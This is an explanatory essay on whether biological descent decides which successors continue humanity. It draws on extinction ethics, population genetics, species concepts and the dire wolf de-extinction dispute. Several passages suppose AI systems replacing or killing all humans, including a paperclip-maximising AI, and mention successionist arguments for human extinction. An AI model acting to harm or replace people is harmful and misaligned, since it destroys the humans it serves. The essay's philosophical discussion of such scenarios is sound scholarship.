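# Biological descent as a test of which successors continue humanity

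## What would it mean for descent to decide who continues humanity?

The descent criterion is the claim that a future population continues humanity because, or only if, it descends biologically from humans. Nobody needs to state it in ordinary life, since everyone now alive had human parents. It matters in the study of human extinction, where philosophers have to say what they want to keep from ending. It also comes up in arguments about genetic engineering, brain emulation and artificial intelligence, any of which might one day produce a successor, meaning a population that takes the place of present humans, whether or not it descends from them.

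Suppose that a million years from now *Homo sapiens* is gone and four populations exist. The first are evolved humans, whose ancestors had children in the ordinary way and changed through selection and chance until a biologist today would classify them as a new species. The second are edited humans, whose ancestors altered the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherited the changes. The third are emulations, computer models that reproduce the workings of particular human brains closely enough to behave as those people would have. The fourth are AI systems that human engineers built and that have since designed newer systems. All four keep archives of human history and call themselves humanity. Which of them, if any, continue humanity?

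A lineage is a chain of ancestors and descendants linked by reproduction. If descent decides who continues humanity, the evolved and edited humans do, because their lineage runs back to people alive now. The emulations and the AI systems do not, at least if copying a brain and building a machine are not forms of reproduction.

### Three strengths and three questions

Descent might be a necessary condition, meaning that a population continues humanity only if it descends from humans. This would exclude the emulations and the AI systems. A population that does descend from humans could still fail to continue humanity on other grounds.

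Descent might instead be sufficient, so that any population with human ancestors continues humanity whatever else is true of it. Under this test, the evolved and edited humans continue humanity, but the status of the other two remains undecided. Anyone who says without qualification that descent decides the matter probably means it is both necessary and sufficient.

A more modest view is that descent is one consideration among several. A population with human ancestors would then have a better claim to continue humanity than an otherwise similar population without them, though other considerations could outweigh descent.

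A convincing case of a population that continues humanity without descending from it would show that descent is not necessary, and a convincing case of descendants who do not continue humanity would show that it is not sufficient. Neither case would refute the modest claim. To do that, a critic needs two populations that differ only in ancestry and a reason to think that this difference doesn't matter. Even then, a defender may answer that ancestry matters only in combination with something else.

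Descent might be meant to answer any of three questions. "Is this being human?" is about classifying an individual. "Has humanity survived?" is about a collective that lasts while its members come and go. "Do we have reason to favour it?" is about what people should want, protect or make sacrifices for. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, describes a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. They are plainly human, but it is much less clear that humanity has survived in them, and she thinks it has not. In another of her cases, Hell on Earth, every human lives a wretched life. One could hold that humanity survives there and still see no reason to want it to continue. We can also have reasons to care about beings that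 are not human. Andrea Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, remarks that AI systems might deserve moral recognition, as some animals do, without being part of humanity.

So someone can think that descent settles none of these questions without favouring the replacement of anybody. Successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good, is one answer to the question of what to favour, and it needs its own arguments. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Émile Torres (2025), who writes on the ethics of extinction, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that a process that kills eight billion people would be terrible, whoever inherits the planet.

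### Definitions already in use

Several of the best-known writers on extinction leave biological descent out of their definitions of humanity, though not always for reasons that count against using it as a test.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined humanity in a 2013 paper as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He argued, as Finneron-Burns quotes him, that we have no grounds for thinking that the biological concept of a species matches "what we have reason to value". If humans evolved or modified themselves so much that they could not have interbred with people alive today, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what we became.

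Bostrom's argument is against caring about the species boundary. His two examples, evolution and self-modification, can both leave the lineage intact, so a believer in descent can accept the whole argument. But his definition of humanity is much broader than the argument supports, because it also includes machines that originated on Earth. Torres points out that if human extinction means there were instances of humanity at one time and none at some later time, then a superintelligent AI that killed every human being would not have caused human extinction, because the AI would itself be an instance of humanity. Bostrom could still object to that outcome, since his notion of existential risk also covers the permanent destruction of the potential for desirable development, but he could not object to it as extinction. The definition may also be broader than he intended, since in 2009 he had written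 that if humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth, its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future.

Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that he speaks of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He adds that the word should include any new kinds of moral agents we "somehow give rise to". Ord's test is the capacity for moral agency, but "give rise to" also requires that the new agents originate with us, whether we build them or give birth to them. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) use "human" to cover *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Since these descendants need not be biological, it is unclear what distinguishes a descendant from a product.

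Writing alone, Greaves (2023) takes a more radical view in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She first considers defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, and raises two objections. First, extinction must come eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be the worry. Second, it would not in itself be cause for concern if our evolved successors came to count as a new species. Being replaced by genetically enhanced posthumans, AI or a mutated competitor species need not be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view" either, provided the replacement had the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. The competitor species is the most relevant example here, since it would be neither descended from humans nor made by them.

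Greaves still ends up with an origin clause, since her best definition of existential catastrophe in terms of extinction is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The clause is there because an alien civilisation elsewhere would exist whatever happened on Earth, so it does not reduce what Earth would lose. Origin matters here for measuring that loss correctly, and kinship plays no part. In the paper's closing section, reproduced in Grilo (2024), a post of excerpts also titled *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves says that a broad reading of "humanity" avoids "fetishization of species boundaries" and secures impartiality between humans and relevantly similar entities.

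How much this counts against descent depends on whether successors should be judged impartially. Greaves mentions in passing a partial point of view "that has special concern for humans", but her argument about successors does not start from it. Partiality means giving extra weight to the interests of those who stand in some relation to you, and a defender of descent may be offering descent as such a relation, one that gives present humans a reason to favour some successors over others. Greaves's definition covers what an impartial observer would mourn, but it does not show that it would be wrong for such a person to mourn anything else.

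Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out how much disagreement the shared vocabulary hides. Two people may both say they oppose human extinction while one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would be glad to see a superior successor take over. To keep such positions apart, Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes several kinds of extinction, three of which matter here:

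- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* disappears and leaves no successor.
- Normative extinction: there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have.

If genetically modified posthumans arise within a few generations and the remaining *Homo sapiens* then die out, the extinction is terminal but not final. The same holds if engineers create intelligent machines and the human population dwindles to nothing. An AI that kills everyone to make paperclips is also a successor, so that extinction isn't final either, but it is normative as well as terminal because the successor does nothing except make paperclips. Consciousness is the attribute most often proposed as missing in a normative extinction. On many views, a world of machines that behaved just as we do but felt nothing would be no better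 than an empty one.

Torres is hostile to the people under discussion and accuses them of caring only about final and normative extinction and hardly at all about the fate of actual humans. The quotations support this charge for some of them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, described himself as cheerful about the human race being in its last century. The quotations from Bostrom and Ord are more guarded. They allow that a transformed humanity could be good, and even that refusing all change could be a grave loss, but neither implies indifference to what happens to people now living.

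The classification is useful whatever one makes of the accusation. In the scene with four populations, terminal extinction has already happened and final extinction has not, regardless of who descends from whom. Descent can matter only to the third kind, normative extinction. Anyone who treats descent as necessary is in effect claiming that a successor without human ancestors lacks something it ought to have, and that its inheriting the world would be a normative extinction however wise or happy it was. But ancestry is an odd requirement to list with consciousness and moral agency, which are facts about what a being is like. Two beings could be exactly alike, down to the last thought, and still differ in ancestry, because it is a fact about their past.

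### The Stupid Virus

In a case Finneron-Burns calls the Stupid Virus, a virus spreads over the Earth and takes away people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens*, and they keep having children for generations, but nobody is capable of complex language any more and there is no new art, music or science. She concludes that humans continue in this case but humanity does not.

If she is right, unbroken biological descent is not enough for humanity to continue. Everyone born after the virus has human parents, yet in her view humanity has not survived in them. This conclusion applies to humanity as a collective, not its individual members. Everyone in her story is still human, as are infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities.

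A defender of sufficiency can resist the step about survival by saying that perhaps humanity does survive the virus but loses most of what made it worth having. Finneron-Burns notes a similar option when she discusses the philosopher Johann Frick, who holds that we have reason to see humanity survive in a flourishing state. Flourishing, she says, might be part of what humanity is or might only be what gives it value. The same could be said of reason. But on this view, survival by descent alone would not preserve what some people hope survival will preserve. Derek Parfit described people for whom the great loss in extinction would be the loss of future science, art and moral progress. As Finneron-Burns says, they should not think the Stupid Virus any better than extinction.

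A better reply is that the case depends on how long the virus lasts. Suppose it dies out after ten generations, so that children begin to talk again and somebody eventually works out how to read. The silent generations then look like a gap in human history rather than its end, and descent connects the people on either side, since nobody could read the libraries in between. So a good part of the case's force comes from assuming that the damage is permanent. If it is permanent, the objection seems sound, at least against anyone who thinks descent is enough to give us reason to favour a future. But the objection doesn't show that descent is unnecessary, because even if human descendants without reason would not continue humanity, it doesn't follow that beings with reason but no human ancestry would.

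Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and she accepts that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. She considers defining humanity only by what it can do, but dislikes the implication that losing *Homo sapiens* would be no loss if uploaded minds or conscious AI could still reason, make discoveries and flourish. The philosopher Derek Shiller drew a version of that conclusion in 2017, arguing that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. To explain why bodies should matter, Finneron-Burns draws on Bernard Williams and the kinship people feel with their own kind.

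Having a human body is different from having human ancestors. If someone assembled a human embryo from bottled chemicals, the result would be a human body without ancestors. The evolved humans of the opening scene have human ancestors but may not have human bodies. Finneron-Burns's paper gives grounds both for excluding them and for including them. She uses "human" only for *Homo sapiens*, yet in a note she presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not consider our evolving into another species of *Homo* to be the extinction of humanity, or especially bad. She takes this as a sign that the species is not what people really care about. If she is right, "human bodies" needs a broader meaning, and the obvious way to broaden it is to include bodies that descend from human ones.

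### Who counts as one of us

Sauchelli offers a property that does this, which he calls H. To have H is to be *Homo sapiens* or any other kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. His example is a future in which environmental damage leads all our successors to develop heritable traits that mark a new species. They still enjoy most of our culture, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. Few would say that we had gone extinct, and H supports that judgment because these successors are organisms properly related to *Homo sapiens*. H also excludes any AI that is not a biological organism.

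He proposes H to address a problem that he thinks many writers on AI risk have not faced. They need a conception of "us" that includes some of our evolved descendants but excludes dangerous AI. Ordinary evolution would count as extinction if the conception were too narrow, and an AI takeover may not count as our extinction if it were so wide that the AI might be one of us. The AI's being dangerous doesn't settle whether to exclude it, because many humans are dangerous to other humans.

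He argues that whether H will do depends on what kind of thing each of us is. Animalism is the view that we are human organisms. Psychological theories hold that we are minds or selves, and that our persistence depends on things like memory, intention and consciousness. The two views differ on whether a person survives when machines keep a body alive after all mental life has ended, because the organism still exists but the mind does not. They also differ on the brain transplants philosophers imagine, where many people feel that a person would go where the brain goes.

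Animalism excludes a non-biological AI, but it must be amended to include the evolved humans. If I am essentially a *Homo sapiens* organism, a being of another species is not the kind of thing I am. Sauchelli therefore describes a version called H-animalism, on which being one of us means being a living organism of some species properly related to ours. He doubts that such an open-ended, either-or property can define what anything fundamentally is. H-animalism also has an implausible implication. If the environment deteriorated so far that people could keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological parts, this would count as our extinction, even if the replacement went perfectly. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

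Psychological theories can support that intuition, since the minds carry on, but for the same reason they may also allow an AI to count as one of us. If minds like ours need a biological nervous system, AIs without one are excluded, and H can be amended to mention this requirement. If the right organisation is enough in any material, then an AI with consciousness and the right continuity of mental states could be one of us, and a world with only such AIs in it might not be a world in which we had died out. Sauchelli is doubtful about this, because he is not yet convinced that consciousness of the relevant kind is possible in non-biological systems. This doubt is about consciousness rather than ancestry, and if it proved unfounded, nothing in the psychological approach would make ancestry matter.

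Another reason to hesitate is that a theory of what each of us is specifies what sort of thing a being must be to resemble us in that respect, but does not obviously settle which later beings carry on from us. If having a certain kind of mind is enough to be one of us, then conscious aliens with good memories have always qualified, yet hardly anyone would say that humanity survives because they do. So the survival question, if not the others, seems to require a condition about origins. In H, the words "properly related" supply that condition. Sauchelli suggests that this relation involves the causal connections biologists would agree to regard as ancestry, and adds that it may also include culture, so that a population could qualify partly by keeping up what we made.

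## What is actually passed down a line of descent?

Sauchelli's property H relies on whatever causal connections biologists regard as ancestry. One is parentage, which links people in a family tree. Another is the inheritance of DNA, which passes down only some branches of that tree. The difference hardly matters over two or three generations, but most of a person's ancestors from a thousand years ago have left that person little or no DNA.

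### From parent to child

Human DNA comes in 23 pairs of chromosomes, with one of each pair from the mother and one from the father. An egg or a sperm contains only one chromosome of each pair, so each parent passes on half of their DNA and the child has a full set.

Chance determines which half of a parent's DNA a child inherits. The chromosome that goes into an egg is often a mixture of the one the woman inherited from her mother and the one she inherited from her father. It follows one of them for a long stretch and then switches to the other. Biologists call this shuffling recombination, and each switch point a crossover. In *Where did your genetic ancestors come from?*, the population geneticist Graham Coop (2017) compares a chromosome to a book in which pages 1 to 253 come from one grandparent and pages 254 to 600 from the other, so that no page is missing.

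A child therefore gets half of its DNA from each parent but only roughly a quarter from each grandparent. In an example from *How much of your genome do you inherit from a particular ancestor?* (Coop, 2013), 45 per cent of the DNA a child gets from its mother might come from her mother and 55 per cent from her father. The unevenness grows with each generation because DNA is passed on in a limited number of large blocks. Coop follows one simulated line from father to father. The ancestor six generations back contributes only two fragments, on chromosomes 5 and 13, and both happen to come from his mother. His father contributes nothing, although some of his other descendants may still carry his DNA.

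### Ancestors who left no DNA

Leaving overlaps aside, a person has 2^k ancestors k generations back, which makes 1,024 at ten generations. The number of blocks grows much more slowly. Consider only the DNA that came from the mother, and leave out the sex chromosomes, which follow special rules. It arrives as 22 chromosomes. Each further generation back adds about 33 crossovers, so k generations back the same DNA lies in about 22 + 33(k − 1) blocks. These blocks come from the 2^(k − 1) ancestors on the mother's side, and the expected number from any one of them is

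(22 + 33(k − 1)) / 2^(k − 1).

The father's side works in the same way. *How many genetic ancestors do I have?* (Coop, 2013) treats the number of blocks as following a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of inheriting no blocks from a given ancestor is then e raised to minus the average. At ten generations the average is 319/512, or about 0.62, so the chance is about 54 per cent. At fifteen generations it is about 97 per cent.

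| Generations back | Ancestors, before overlaps | Expected blocks from each | Chance of no block | Ancestors who left a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 9.6 | under 0.01% | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 2.0 | 14% | about 220 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.62 | 54% | about 475 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.03 | 97% | about 950 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 | 99.9% | about 1,300 |

The formula is an approximation, but Coop found that it fits simulations based on real recombination data. The figure of 33 crossovers is open to revision. *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* reports 539 crossovers in eight children of one family, or about 34 per egg or sperm. *Common variation in meiosis genes shapes human recombination and aneuploidy* reports averages of 49.3 per egg and 32.0 per sperm from a far larger sample of 46,861 embryos. With the midpoint of about 41, the chance of inheriting nothing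 from an ancestor falls to 47 per cent at ten generations and 96 per cent at fifteen, and it first exceeds half at eleven generations instead of ten.

"Nothing" here means no large block. Stretches a few hundred DNA letters long also pass between paired chromosomes through gene conversion, which happens more often than crossing over. Coop estimates that this adds about 7,000 genetic ancestors at fourteen generations, but together these extra ancestors account for less than one five-thousandth of the genome.

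The number of genealogical ancestors doubles with each generation back, but the number of genetic ancestors soon grows by only about 66 per generation. *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations* quotes a comparison in which a descendant of Robert Burns, born in 1759, probably carries some of his genes, but someone descended by a single line from Shakespeare, born in 1564, would probably carry none. Almost anyone with European ancestry descends from Charlemagne, yet the chance of having inherited DNA from him through any particular line is below one in 100 million.

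### Everyone's ancestor or nobody's

The number of ancestors can't keep doubling for long. With 25-year generations, a person would have had about 1.1 trillion ancestors a thousand years ago, when, according to *Zen and deep evolution*, Europe had some 50 million people. The same people must therefore appear many times in the tree. Coop, in *Our vast, shared family tree* (2017), simulated a population of 100,000 and traced one member's ancestors. The first repeats appeared nine generations back, where 508 people filled 512 places. At fifteen generations, fewer than 25,000 people filled nearly 33,000 places.

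Everybody else's tree runs into the same limit, so the trees merge. In 1999 the statistician Joseph Chang worked out how fast this happens in a population of constant size N where each child's parents are a random pair from the generation before. A person's tree has 2^k places k generations back, which equals N when k = log₂N. Chang proved that in a large population the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive almost certainly lived about that many generations ago, or 20 generations for a million people. The identical ancestors point comes at about 1.77 log₂N generations, or 35 for a million people. Each person who lived before that point was an ancestor either of everyone now alive or of nobody now alive, and about 80 per cent were ancestors of everyone. Derrida, Manrubia and Zanette (2000), in *On the genealogy of a population of biparental individuals*, found that two people's trees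 go from 1 per cent alike to 99 per cent alike within 14 generations, whatever the size of the population.

*Specieslike clusters based on identical ancestor points* (Alexander, 2026) gives an informal argument for why a person eventually becomes an ancestor of either everyone or no one. A population can be divided into one woman's descendants and non-descendants. Two descendants have children who are descendants, and two non-descendants have children who are not, but the children of a mixed couple are always descendants. Mixed couples therefore add only to her descendants, who should eventually make up the whole population unless they die out.

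Real people don't pick partners at random worldwide. Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Chang tried to allow for this in a 2004 paper in *Nature*, which the anthropologist John Hawks describes in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*. They modelled humanity as a network of local populations with limited links between continents, in which a small fraction of each generation moved to another population. They also assumed that no large group had stayed completely isolated for long. With random mating, the most recent common ancestor would have lived about 1,000 years ago. In the network model, the date was between 3,000 and 4,000 years ago, and about 3,400 in the most detailed version. The identical ancestors point is earlier and less certain. Freethought Blogs' *Why we look different despite having identical ancestors* gives the paper's date as about 5,000 years ago, while Alexander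 says only that it probably falls within the past ten thousand years.

Many readers doubted that isolated groups could share so recent an ancestor. Olson replied, in Zimmer's *More on Common Ancestors* (2004), that long-range migration isn't necessary, and that people only need to have children with someone from the next village now and then. This now looks too strong. Kelleher, Etheridge and colleagues (2015), in *Spread of pedigree versus genetic ancestry in spatially distributed populations*, modelled purely local movement and found that ancestry spreads as a wave, advancing each generation by roughly the distance between a parent's home and a child's. If that distance is a few kilometres, ancestry takes thousands of generations to spread around the world, compared with hundreds in the 2004 model. Occasional long journeys speed this up greatly, and the researchers suggest that the true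 figure may lie between the two.

Hawks is more confident in the recent dates. Genetic evidence gathered since 2004 shows South Asian ancestry reaching Aboriginal Australians and South American ancestry reaching Polynesians within the last several thousand years, and he thinks the model's migration rates were probably too low. His hardest case is Tasmania, which the rising sea cut off some 12,000 years ago. There is no evidence that anyone crossed between then and the arrival of European ships in the 1600s. If nobody crossed, the common ancestor of everyone alive in 1700 must have lived before the flooding. British colonisation from 1803 brought disease and murder, and within a century all the remaining descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians also had British or other ancestors. The common ancestor of people alive today can therefore be thousands of years more recent than that of people alive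 in 1700.

### Two meanings of lineage

A genealogical lineage is an unbroken chain of parents and children. A genetic lineage is a chain along which some DNA has also been passed down. Mathieson and Scally (2020) point out in *What is ancestry?* that full siblings have the same genealogical ancestry but different genetic ancestry, because they inherited different pieces of DNA from the same two parents. In the extreme case, a person has many descendants but none of their DNA survives. Gravel and Steel (2014) call such people ghosts in *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations*. In *To what extent does genealogical ancestry imply genetic ancestry?*, Matsen and Evans (2008) give an example in which the most recent common ancestor of a whole population is a ghost. DNA can also come from something nobody counts as a forebear. A reader of Coop's blog observed that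 retroviruses have contributed DNA to the human genome.

The descent criterion has to mean either genealogical or genetic descent. The genetic version gives odd results for individuals. Two sisters might each have a descendant twelve generations later, but only one sister might have passed any DNA to hers, purely because of where some crossovers fell. It's hard to believe that only one sister's line has continued. Coop has met people who wouldn't trace their family tree beyond eight generations because they guessed that many people further back weren't their ancestors. He answers that a distant grandmother shaped who her son was, and that inheriting a tiny fraction of her genome would hardly have made Coop resemble her anyway.

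The second point is right, but the first appeals to influence, and a woman can influence an adopted son just as much. Being necessary for her later descendants' existence doesn't make her their ancestor either, since whoever introduced her to her husband was also necessary. She is their ancestor because a chain of parents and children connects her to them. After enough generations, that chain may be all that connects two people on a genealogical line, with no DNA shared through that line.

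### Descendants and relatives

Descent also differs from relatedness. Chimpanzees and humans share ancestors who lived millions of years ago, but neither descends from the other. If humanity died out, chimpanzees would be among its closest surviving relatives, but humanity's line would still have ended. If their descendants later developed language and science, they would resemble the other intelligent species whose fate, as Bostrom wrote in 2009, would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Relatedness is mutual and comes in degrees, and if all life on Earth has a common origin, every living thing is related to humans. A criterion based on relatedness would therefore need a cut-off point, which a criterion based on descent does not.

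Talk of "shared DNA" makes it easy to confuse descent with genetic similarity. Mathieson and Scally argue that most statements about ancestry based on genetic tests are really statements about genetic similarity. A test that places someone's ancestors in Ireland may have found only that the person has relatives living there now. The person and those relatives could have inherited the same DNA from people who lived somewhere else. Similarity can be a clue to common ancestry, but it doesn't show who descends from whom. If the test were similarity, the embryo made from bottled chemicals would qualify despite having no ancestors.

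### One person's line and everyone's

The models suggest that any line of descent that lasts long enough merges with the others. If eight billion people mated at random, the first person to become an ancestor of everybody would do so in about 33 generations, and after about 58 generations each person now alive would be an ancestor of everybody or of nobody. Real populations would take longer. Once the merging is complete, my descendants and my neighbour's are the same people, if we both have any, so neither of us can favour our own over the other's. Kelleher and colleagues note that ancestors still differ widely in how much they contribute, so one person may have a larger share in this common posterity than another.

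Over long periods, then, the descent criterion can only apply to populations. This also partly resolves the problem with DNA. Any one ancestor may leave a descendant no DNA, but a person's whole genome, apart from new mutations, was spread among their ancestors in every earlier generation. So if all of a future population's ancestors alive today are human, its DNA also comes from humans, even though most of those ancestors contributed none to any given member.

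A defender of descent has to say how much of a population's ancestry must be human, and the answer will be a matter of degree. One human ancestor can't be enough. If a lone human joined a million non-human beings who could interbreed with us, and had as many children as anyone else there, Chang's calculation gives about an 80 per cent chance that the whole population would descend from that human within about 35 generations. Yet the human's expected share of the population's DNA would be about one part in a million, and it would be absurd to say that such a population continued humanity. Neanderthals raise the same question in a real case, since Coop traces about 2 per cent of his own genome to them.

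Merging also requires people to keep mixing. Alexander imagines colonists who leave for space with no children on Earth and never have contact with it again. Somebody who stays behind could become an ancestor of everyone on Earth and of none of the colonists, however long both populations last. Both populations would descend from the humanity before the launch, but Alexander argues that they would inevitably diverge over millions of years and could not both remain human forever.

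## Does humanity end when its descendants become a new species?

Descent has no natural stopping point. Everyone alive today descends from fish that lived about 400 million years ago, but it would be a stretch to call humanity a continuation of those fish. If descent alone were enough, even descendants who became something like barnacles would continue humanity. A defender of descent who finds this too generous will want a cut-off, and the obvious one is the point where the descendants stop being *Homo sapiens*. Alexander's colonists, out of contact with Earth for millions of years, would presumably reach it. Whether this cut-off works depends on what a species is.

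### What biologists mean by a species

Biologists define "species" in many ways. The evolutionary biologist Vincent Lynch, in *Colossal Disinformation*, counts up to 27 definitions. Under the most familiar, the biological species concept, a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Under the phylogenetic species concept, it is a group with a shared ancestry and a feature that distinguishes it from other groups. The morphological concept is based on bodily form. Davinack and Daniels (2026), in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, also describe an ecological concept, based on the niche an organism occupies, and an evolutionary concept, under which a species is a lineage with its own tendencies and historical fate.

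These definitions often agree about animals living side by side, but much less about a lineage over time, which may change as a whole or split in two.

| Basis of the species | The lineage changes without splitting | The lineage splits in two |
|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | No clear answer, since early and late members never meet | Two species once the branches can no longer interbreed |
| Shared ancestry | A new species when a new distinguishing feature has spread to everyone; on stricter versions, never | Two species once biologists can tell the branches apart, which may be long before interbreeding becomes impossible |
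| Shared traits | A new species once the change is large enough | One species or two, depending on how different the branches look |

The interbreeding test is hard to apply across time. People today can't have children with Julius Caesar or with anyone who will live a million years from now, simply because they live at different times. We can instead ask whether two people could have had children if they had met, as Bostrom did when he imagined descendants too changed to interbreed with us. But each generation could breed with the ones just before and after it, so no generation is the first of a new species. If the ability to interbreed puts neighbouring generations in the same species, then the first and last generations in a long line are also in the same species, even though they could not interbreed with each other.

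### Changing names and dying out

Palaeontologists meet this problem when they follow a series of fossils up through layers of rock. If the bones at the top look different enough from those at the bottom, palaeontologists give the later ones a new species name. The older species then disappears from the record although no population died out. This is called pseudo-extinction, as opposed to true extinction, in which the last members die and leave no descendants. Many palaeontologists think the Ice Age bison *Bison antiquus* disappeared in this way, by evolving into the modern American bison. Counting each change of name as an extinction would overestimate how often species die out.

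If our descendants evolve as a single population until future palaeontologists classify them as a new species, the end of *Homo sapiens* will be a pseudo-extinction. In Torres's terms, it will be a terminal extinction but not a final one. It's hard to see why anyone would mourn the change of classification itself. They might mourn the loss of things such as music or kindness, but those could disappear long before or after it.

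The entomologist Willi Hennig, who wanted classification to follow the branching of lineages, proposed a convention that removes such boundaries. Under it, a lineage remains one species, however much it changes, until it splits. The parent species then ends and two new ones begin, even if one branch is indistinguishable from the parent.

This convention makes sense when two branches have an equal claim to be the parent species, because picking one would be arbitrary and picking both would turn two species into one. But the result is strange when the branches are unequal. Suppose forty lizards drift to an island on a log and their descendants become a new species. Under Hennig's convention, the mainland species has then ended, even though it has millions of members and none of them has changed. Many biologists would rather say that the mainland species survived and the island species budded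 off from it.

### Species as historical individuals

Hennig's species have a beginning, an end and a place in history. The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in 1974 that all species are like this, and the philosopher David Hull defended the same idea in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). Philosophers had traditionally treated a species as a class, which includes anything with the right features, wherever it is. Gold is a class, since any atom with 79 protons is gold, whichever galaxy it formed in. Hull argued that species could not evolve if they were classes. Evolution happens to populations that live in particular places and pass their characteristics on to the next generation, so a species has to be a historical entity, located in space and time, which Hull called an individual. On this view, an organism is part of its species, much as a cell is part of a body.

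On Hull's view, membership of a species depends on descent. An essay in New Humanist compares it to membership of a royal family, which depends on who your parents are and not on any feature of your body. Suppose life began independently on a distant planet and, by coincidence, produced a woman who matched someone in Leeds atom for atom. She would have the same DNA and seem to remember the same childhood, but she would not be *Homo sapiens* because she would have no human ancestors. For the same reason, an extinct species could never evolve a second time, even if a later species resembled it exactly.

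Hull's view is about classification, so it gives the descent criterion less support than it may seem to. It covers which species the woman belongs to, but not whether we would have any less reason to help her. It also doesn't settle where the species ends. A being must belong to the human lineage to be *Homo sapiens*, but its distant descendants will belong to that lineage too, and some of them may be a different species.

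Some philosophers would reject even the verdict about classification. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam inspired a theory on which members of a natural kind share a hidden internal structure, which both makes them members and explains why they look and behave as they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* explains that Kripke assumed tigers have an internal structure that makes them grow into striped, meat-eating quadrupeds. If such a structure is what makes humans human, the woman on the other planet is human too.

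According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on species, biologists have struggled to identify traits that all members of a species have and nothing else has. This is unsurprising, because a mutation can take a trait away from some members without removing them from the species, and another species can evolve the same trait.

The philosopher Michael Devitt, who set out to revive essentialism in 2008, replies that biologists still make generalisations about species that need explaining. Indian rhinos have one horn and African rhinos two, and at least part of the explanation must lie inside the rhinos. He also points out that a definition based on interbreeding explains what makes a group a species, but not what makes an animal a member of one species rather than another. These are good points, but they don't show that ancestry is irrelevant. Genes could explain what the members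 of a species are like while ancestry determines which organisms are members. Devitt himself has since argued that the essence of a species is partly historical.

In *On the Metaphysics of Species*, Crane also finds the standard arguments for Hull's view unpersuasive, though she thinks certain species concepts entail it. If she is right, the woman's classification depends on the old dispute over which species concept to use, and someone who defines species by shared traits has no reason to exclude her.

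### The dire wolves

Newspapers covered this dispute in April 2025, when the biotechnology company Colossal announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old ear bone and compared it with the DNA of living relatives. They then took cells from the blood of a grey wolf and made 20 edits in 14 genes, aiming for a larger body and a thick, pale coat. They transferred the nuclei of the edited cells into egg cells, and domestic dogs carried the embryos and gave birth to three white pups. Two more pups, made from the cells of a second grey wolf, were born in 2026, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026).

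Some of the edits did not come from dire wolves. Lynch quotes a company statement that 15 of the 20 were extinct variants. The dire wolf's pale coat seems to have come from changes in three pigment genes, but variation in those genes can make grey wolves deaf or blind, so the team disabled two other genes instead. The Wildlife Society says this way of producing a white coat was taken from domestic dogs. On its question-and-answer page, however, Colossal counts all 20 edits as dire wolf variants. Even if they were, they would be a tiny fraction of the difference between the species. Colossal has said that the two genomes are 99.5 per cent identical, and a palaeogeneticist quoted in Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* pointed out that this leaves more than 12 million differences.

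Colossal defends calling its animals dire wolves on the grounds that biologists have not agreed on a single species concept. It uses the morphological concept, under which an animal that looks like a dire wolf can be a dire wolf. Its chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, has also described the animals as "grey wolves with 20 edits". When Live Science asked about this, the company repeated that it had brought the dire wolf back.

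Specialists outside Colossal were mostly unconvinced. The geneticist Jacob Höglund (2025), in *How to clone a Dire Wolf?*, found the science impressive but denied that the result was a dire wolf. "Other than the company, nobody is calling them dire wolves," the wolf researcher Joey Hinton told the Wildlife Society. The biologist Jerry Coyne (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux “dire wolves”*, objects that on Colossal's definition you could make a dire wolf by breeding a dog to be big and white. Lynch adds that if 20 mutations were enough for a new species, every child would be a different species from its parents, since they differ by about 150. Lynch's comparison is a little unfair, because Colossal claims to have chosen edits that matter rather than any 20.

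The specialists agreed that the pups are not dire wolves, but for different reasons. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, which is the International Union for Conservation of Nature's group of experts on wild dogs and wolves, rejected the claim in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025). It denied that the pups were even proxies for dire wolves, partly because there was no evidence that they differed in form from grey wolves or resembled dire wolves. Davinack and Daniels appeal to descent instead. The dire wolf lineage separated from the ancestors of living wolves about 5.7 million years ago, and the pups come from the grey wolf side of that split. Editing in a few dire wolf variants doesn't change their descent, and Davinack and Daniels call the mistake of thinking it does "lineage–genome conflation".

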